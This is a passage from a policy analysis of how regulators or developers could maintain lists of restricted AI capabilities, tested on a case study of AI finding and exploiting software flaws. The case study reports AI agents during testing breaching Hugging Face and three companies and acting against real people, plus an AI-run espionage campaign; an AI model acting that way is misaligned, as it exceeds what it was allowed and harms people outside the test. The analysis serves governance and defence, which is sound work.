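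A developer can use this procedure to show that a model's risk has fallen, for example because software makers have fixed the flaws it could exploit. It can't correct a mistake the Commission made at the start, because the reasons have to be new. It is also open only to developers whose models the Commission designated. A developer whose arguments failed at the notification stage has no equivalent right under the Article. Even for the others, the six-month wait makes the right nearly useless, because a developer can replace a model in that time, as Anthropic did when it replaced Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.5.

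The classification now has greater consequences. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

A developer that thinks the Commission made a mistake can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Two cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggest how such a challenge might go. The Commission designates platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large" and gives them extra duties. It designated the fashion retailer Zalando in April 2023, counting more than 83 million users. Zalando said it had about 30 million, because only the part of its site where other companies sell goods counted as a platform.

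According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), the judges accepted that distinction but ruled against Zalando because it couldn't separate the users who had seen other sellers' goods from those who had not, so the Commission could count them all. An AI developer with poor test records may face the same problem. The judgment came more than 28 months after the designation, by which time a developer would probably have replaced its model several times. Bringing such a case doesn't suspend the decision unless the court orders a suspension.

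Amazon challenged the rule instead of its own designation, arguing that it violated the freedom to conduct a business, among other rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025) explains that the General Court accepted that the duties interfered with this freedom but found them justified. The General Court held that lawmakers had broad discretion and had made no manifest error in treating such large platforms as a risk to society. A court that applied this approach to AI would look for clear mistakes in the issuer's decision and would be unlikely to decide for itself whether a capability was dangerous.

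### Limits that developers agree among themselves

Developers could avoid fighting a regulator by writing a common list themselves, but then their own customers could sue them. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of paying US users. They allege that an illegal agreement among competitors reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

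*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies replacing competition with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by its own decision. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several companies, that called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

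Four public statements on one day may not amount to an agreement, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that they did. A shared list of forbidden capabilities, with thresholds and dates, would make an agreement much easier to prove. Good intentions might not make the list lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The European court's approach in the swimmers' case is more favorable to such a list because it allows restrictions that serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary.

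Amodei asked the US government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption. Donald Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation, so in September neither a waiver nor a government list looked likely.

The safest arrangement is for a public body to decide what goes on the list. Each developer would submit its evidence separately and obey the result because the law required it. OpenAI's later proposal that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability would carry much less legal risk if a regulator set the limits. A private list is still possible if each company adopts it independently, but then any of them could drop it.

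### A petition to change the list

The issuer of an AI list should copy WADA's rule for individual cases. In a case about one model, the developer could dispute the test, the interpretation of a catch-all clause, its own fault and the refusal of an exemption, but not whether the capability belongs on the list. Anyone who thought an entry was wrong could petition the issuer to change it, and the issuer should guarantee an answer, which WADA doesn't. Petitions should also be open to people who want a stricter list, since the public currently has no way to contest what a company leaves out of its own safety framework.

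Petitioners should identify the entry, propose new wording and provide evidence that others can check. The swimmers' failure to name a better limit shows why the wording matters. Unlike someone requesting a reassessment under the AI Act, petitioners could also argue that the issuer was wrong from the start. They would need new evidence only when repeating a failed petition.

On the twice-yearly list, a petition that arrived just before the evidence deadline would get a provisional answer with the draft, within 3 weeks, and a final answer with the published edition, after 14 weeks. A petition that arrived just after the deadline would miss that edition and wait 26 weeks longer for each answer. Across all petitions, the final answer would take 27 weeks on average. That is slow for a developer with a finished model, but the developer could meanwhile ask for a ruling on whether the entry covers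 the model.

If the issuer missed its deadline, the petitioner could treat that as a refusal and go to an independent reviewer. The reviewer would check whether the issuer had considered the evidence and given reasons consistent with it. If not, the reviewer would send the entry back to the issuer with a new deadline, and the entry would stay in force until then. The reviewer could not strike out entries, because that power would make it a second issuer, probably with less expertise.

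Large companies could flood the issuer with petitions, especially now that AI can draft them, so the issuer shouldn't count on receiving as few comments as WADA does. It should answer each distinct argument once, however many people make it.

A government would have trouble barring every challenge to the list in individual cases. Athletes accept the Code as a condition of competing, but a developer facing prosecution has made no such agreement. In *Touby* the US Supreme Court accepted that a criminal defendant may challenge the temporary order behind the charge. If a developer raised such a challenge, the tribunal could decide everything else and send the question of the entry's validity to the one court responsible for it. The tribunal would impose no penalty until that court ruled, and the ruling would apply to every developer.

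When a petition succeeds, the issuer must also decide what happens to developers it has already penalised. If the entry was justified by the evidence available when they broke it, the fine should stand, because otherwise companies would gain by ignoring any entry they expected to overturn. Restrictions still in force on their models should end on the same day as the entry. If the issuer overlooked evidence it already had, it should refund the fine.

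## Testing the procedures on a real case: AI that finds software flaws

There is dated evidence of AI's ability to find flaws in software, so this case can be used to test how the procedures for listing, revision and exemptions would have performed. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to break in. An exploit is a working attack that uses one. Defenders need to find flaws to repair them, but few apart from professional testers need exploits. The test therefore uses the category from the earlier example, which covered systems that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help.

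### What became public, and when

According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, published in April 2025, already included "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

The first strong public evidence came from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, seven AI systems searched 54 million lines of code containing 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), published on 8 August, reports that together they found 54 of the flaws (86%, up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier) and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. By March 2026 the finalists had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *SoK*, a February 2026 analysis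 of the contest, credits the teams with technical advances but also identifies unresolved limitations.

The first serious incident also dates from 2025. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a report Anthropic made that autumn of a large espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen is a consultancy with an interest in the subject. The campaign also showed that AI could run a break-in, which is different from finding new flaws.

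In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. The model had found 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real, but when asked to turn Firefox flaws into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. On 7 April Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company's next model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. It had also found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one, and over 99% of them were still unrepaired. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing. It also published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security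 Worries*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its own results the same month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (a later version succeeded in 6). AISI cautioned that the network was small and weakly defended, with no security staff trying to stop the attack. On 30 April it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview.

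Several accidents followed in the summer. In July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*). OpenAI then said the agent was its own model, under internal testing (TechNews, 2026, *Hugging Face 遭攻擊還原真相，竟是 OpenAI 模型闖禍*). In August AISI reported that agents in one of its own tests had taken sustained action against real people. In September Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test, according to The Record.

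The number of recorded flaws also rose sharply. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the public catalogue had gained 100,222 entries by 13 November 2026, against 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of what the firm was seeing to AI-assisted searching.

The strongest and most recent test result comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. In every completed run, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2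 Astra a head start.

| Kind of evidence | First public | What it could justify at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Contest results | August 2025 | Monitoring |
| Serious incident | Autumn 2025 | Perhaps an entry on running attacks, but not this one |
| Developer's tests of exploit building | April 2026 | An emergency request |
| Independent government tests | April 2026 | Listing |
| Accident during testing | July 2026 | Stricter rules for testers |
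| Official counts of the surge in flaws | September 2026 | Confirming that the whole field had changed |

### When a committee could have listed it

A careful committee would probably not have listed the ability after the 2025 contest. The systems had shown they could find and repair flaws, and four of the seven teams released theirs as free software on the day of the results. A listing would have restricted tools that the US government was paying people to give to defenders. It would have been better to put the ability on a monitoring programme.

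Monitoring would have given little warning, however. A report covering January to March 2026 would have shown Opus 4.6 finding many flaws and exploiting almost none. The jump in the ability to exploit flaws came between one model and the next, and Anthropic had not specifically trained for it.

The evidence in April 2026 was good enough to act on. Anthropic's results were positive, and so were those of AISI, a separate team using its own tasks. In the earlier example, two independent positives were enough to justify even a heavy restriction. The sceptics' objection about the undefended network was reasonable, but Mythos Preview had also exploited flaws in real operating systems and browsers.

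If only public evidence counts, the first evidence dates from 7 April 2026. Anthropic's researchers had been collecting their results for about a month before that, so a duty to report dangerous abilities could have started the process in March.

### Three ways of revising the list

The three regimes use the timetables described earlier, with quarterly editions starting in January, April, July and October. The emergency route supplements WADA's yearly list, and its dates are calculated as if Anthropic had filed a request on the day of its announcement.

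| Regime | Date the entry binds | Coverage delay | Growth in AI's ability meanwhile | Delay if the evidence had come a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, on WADA's calendar | 1 January 2027 | 269 days | 3.7 times | 604 days |
| Quarterly | 1 July 2026 | 85 days | 1.5 times | 147 days |
| Yearly, with an emergency route | 10 April 2026 for new releases, 21 April for existing models | 3 days, or 14 for existing models | Less than 1.1 times | Unchanged |

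The growth figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which estimates METR-style time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

The growth figures are probably too low, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the February trend. AISI's longest tasks take people 12 hours, and the new models solved nearly all of them, so AISI could not measure how far the models exceeded the trend. On METR's broader set of software tasks, AISI puts the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.2 months. Using that doubling time would make the yearly list's figure 4.3 instead of 3.7.

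Comparing Mythos Preview with models that anyone can download is more useful for judging the delay. AISI found that recent downloadable models performed about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap held, downloadable models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The yearly entry would have taken effect after that. The quarterly entry would have been in full effect for between five weeks and four months before downloadable models caught up. The emergency entry would have been in full effect for about four to seven months, which defenders could have used for repairs.

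The gap may be longer in this case, because Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

### How far hindsight helps

The table overstates how well the yearly list performs, because Anthropic happened to make its announcement about three weeks before the April draft closed. An announcement in May would have delayed the entry until January 2028. The quarterly result also depended on evidence arriving just before a cut-off, so only the emergency result is independent of scheduled dates.

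The evidence also looks clearer now than it did in April. A committee that extended the trend early in 2026 would have expected an ability like Mythos Preview's around November, seven months later than it arrived. Given that forecast, a list revised yearly would have seemed nearly fast enough.

Hindsight also helps in wording an entry. A committee in early 2025 could easily have tied one to a set of hacking exercises that models soon mastered. Harder tests become outdated quickly too. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra passed every attempt it completed, so the test separated strong models from weaker ones for about one generation.

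The three-day result depends on a second team already having access to the model. AISI had access because it had tested Mythos Preview before deployment. An issuer without access would have to arrange it after receiving the request, and the process would probably take more than three days.

It also needs Anthropic to file the request. Anthropic had already decided not to sell its model, so a listing would have done it little harm while holding back any competitor about to release something similar. GPT-5.5 was generally available by 30 April. The evidence would have justified the request, but a panel would have been right to ask Anthropic about its own interest in the listing.

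### What an entry would have stopped

The entry would have covered GPT-5.5 whether OpenAI released it before or after 10 April, but OpenAI had already added safeguards under its own threshold. The entry would probably have delayed the release while an outside team checked those safeguards. The check might have been worth a few weeks' delay, but its benefit would have been much smaller than that of preventing an attack.

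The incidents are a harder test. This table dates each one by when it became public.

| Incident | Became public | Would an entry in force from April 2026 have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI | Autumn 2025 | No, it happened too early |
| OpenAI's model breached Hugging Face | July 2026 | Only if the entry covered tests inside the company |
| AISI's agents acted against real people | August 2026 | Only if exempt testers had to contain their models |
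| Suspected Chinese attackers used AI against an Asian country's government bodies | August 2026 | Probably not, unless they used a model from a developer bound by the list |
| Gemini breached three companies | September 2026 | Only if exempt testers had to contain their models |

An entry that restricted only release would have stopped none of the five incidents. It could still be useful, because Anthropic did withhold its model and nobody can count the attacks that a general release would have caused. But three of the five incidents happened during testing, which the emergency procedure exempts.

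Testers' exemptions should therefore come with conditions, and AISI has already adopted some suitable ones. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests after the August incident. Before resuming most of its testing at the start of October, it tightened its agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. An issuer that relied on AISI alone would have had no independent source for its riskiest tests during the pause. The gap came at a bad time, because OpenAI was deciding in August whether Astra had reached its Critical threshold.

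The entry's wording also has a gap. It covers previously unknown flaws, but attackers can also study a published repair and use it to attack computers whose owners haven't installed it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported in Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026), describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent found. Attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to build attacks from published repairs than to discover new flaws. Restricting the model that found the BeyondTrust flaw would have delayed a useful discovery, and the attackers might not have needed a listed model. The entry should also cover building exploits for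 known flaws that remain widely unrepaired.

### What it would have cost defenders

An entry that covered finding flaws would have restricted much of the useful work done outside Anthropic. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic accounts for only 442 of the flaws recorded in 2026 up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the total. Many other researchers and companies found the rest, often with AI tools.

An entry that covers only models that can both find and exploit flaws avoids most of this problem. Opus 4.6, which was good at finding bugs, would have remained available. But the distinction between finding and exploiting flaws is becoming less useful, because Carlini and colleagues observed that the same improvements make a model better at both repairing and exploiting them. Most new leading models may soon meet the entry's criteria, and defenders would then depend on exemptions or on safeguards that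 block only the building of exploits.

Project Glasswing shows roughly what exemptions could achieve. Its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations, provided they met its conditions. At the same rate per organisation, they would have found about 30,000 flaws in eight weeks. That is an upper limit, since the first partners included companies with unusually large amounts of code.

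Checking and repairing flaws was also a bigger bottleneck than finding them. Anthropic had human experts check reports before it sent them to the people responsible for the software, and those people had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws by April. Giving thousands more organisations access would mostly have added to the backlog. Among defenders, a restriction would have most hurt small projects and independent researchers who could repair a flaw in their own code the same day but weren't important enough to be invited. An issuer could exempt anyone testing code that they maintain, at least through a service that shows them the flaw and a proposed repair without an exploit.

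Evidence on how much attackers gained from the surge is mixed. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. VulnCheck also found that the exploited share of all recorded flaws had stayed near 1.4%, but at a constant share, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the number of recorded flaws does. Google, which counts more narrowly, found 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Those figures imply an annual rate about two thirds higher, while the number of flaws disclosed each month doubled between January and August.

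The April entry seems worthwhile if it came with quick exemptions. It would have delayed a few commercial releases and some independent research, but it would have given defenders better tools than most attackers had for several months. An entry starting in January 2027 would be hard to justify on the same grounds, because attackers could probably already download comparable models.

### What developers and governments did instead

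OpenAI and Anthropic did almost the opposite of what their published lists would suggest. OpenAI had listed the ability a year earlier and made GPT-5.5 generally available with safeguards. Anthropic had said in an earlier framework that the ability might need its own threshold, but dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later it withheld Mythos Preview, although no cyber threshold in its framework required it to.

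Willison (2026), a software developer, called the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* because the industry needed time to prepare. But the industry got less time than Anthropic might have hoped. Willison noted 23 days later that GPT-5.5 was comparable and already available to everyone. OpenAI's safeguards reduced the danger, so the two releases weren't equivalent, but a shared entry would have put the same conditions on both companies from April.

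Governments mostly tested models and gave advice. AISI published an evaluation within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and on 23 July it and its US counterpart released a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In December, after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

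None of these steps restricted a model. Governments had produced evidence that could have supported a listing within a month, but they had no shared list to add the ability to. The only restrictions in April were those each developer had chosen for itself.

### Four measures for an auditor

An auditor could judge whether a restricted capability list is current by calculating four figures each year. This case supplies some of those figures for each regime.

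| Measure | Yearly | Quarterly | Yearly, with an emergency route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage delay | 269 days | 85 days | 3 days |
| Share of serious incidents involving unlisted capabilities | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Share of temporary entries confirmed or dropped on time | None made | None made | Not due until 1 January 2027 |
| Share of entries never applied | Not yet in force | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

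Coverage delay is the most informative of the four, but an issuer can make it look shorter by choosing a late date for the first evidence. The yearly list's delay would be 511 days if it were counted from the 2025 contest. The auditor should therefore set the date, using the first evidence that met the issuer's published standard, and ask developers when their own tests first showed the ability.

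The incident measure is crude when there are only five incidents. The quarterly and emergency regimes tie, although the emergency entry took effect 82 days earlier, because none of the five became public in between. The measure also shows only whether an entry existed, not whether it prevented anything. The auditor should also publish a count of the incidents in which somebody broke the rule, since those point to weak enforcement.

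The auditor needs a record of several temporary entries to apply the third measure. The US order on fentanyl-related drugs would have failed it, because Congress kept extending the restriction past its original deadline. For the emergency entry on software flaws, the auditor could already check whether the panel had answered comments and reviewed the entry by day 45 (22 May).

If a high share of a list's entries have never been applied, the list may be full of old or imaginary dangers. OpenAI's framework has six thresholds, two in each of three areas. By September 2026 the company had applied at least three of them, if its precautionary treatment of GPT-5 counts, so at most half had never been used. But an entry can also be unused because it was added before the danger appeared. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity had no effect on any model for about 16 months, until the company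 concluded that Astra had reached it. An auditor should ask for an explanation only when an entry has gone unused for, say, three years, and should accept the explanation that the danger still exists.
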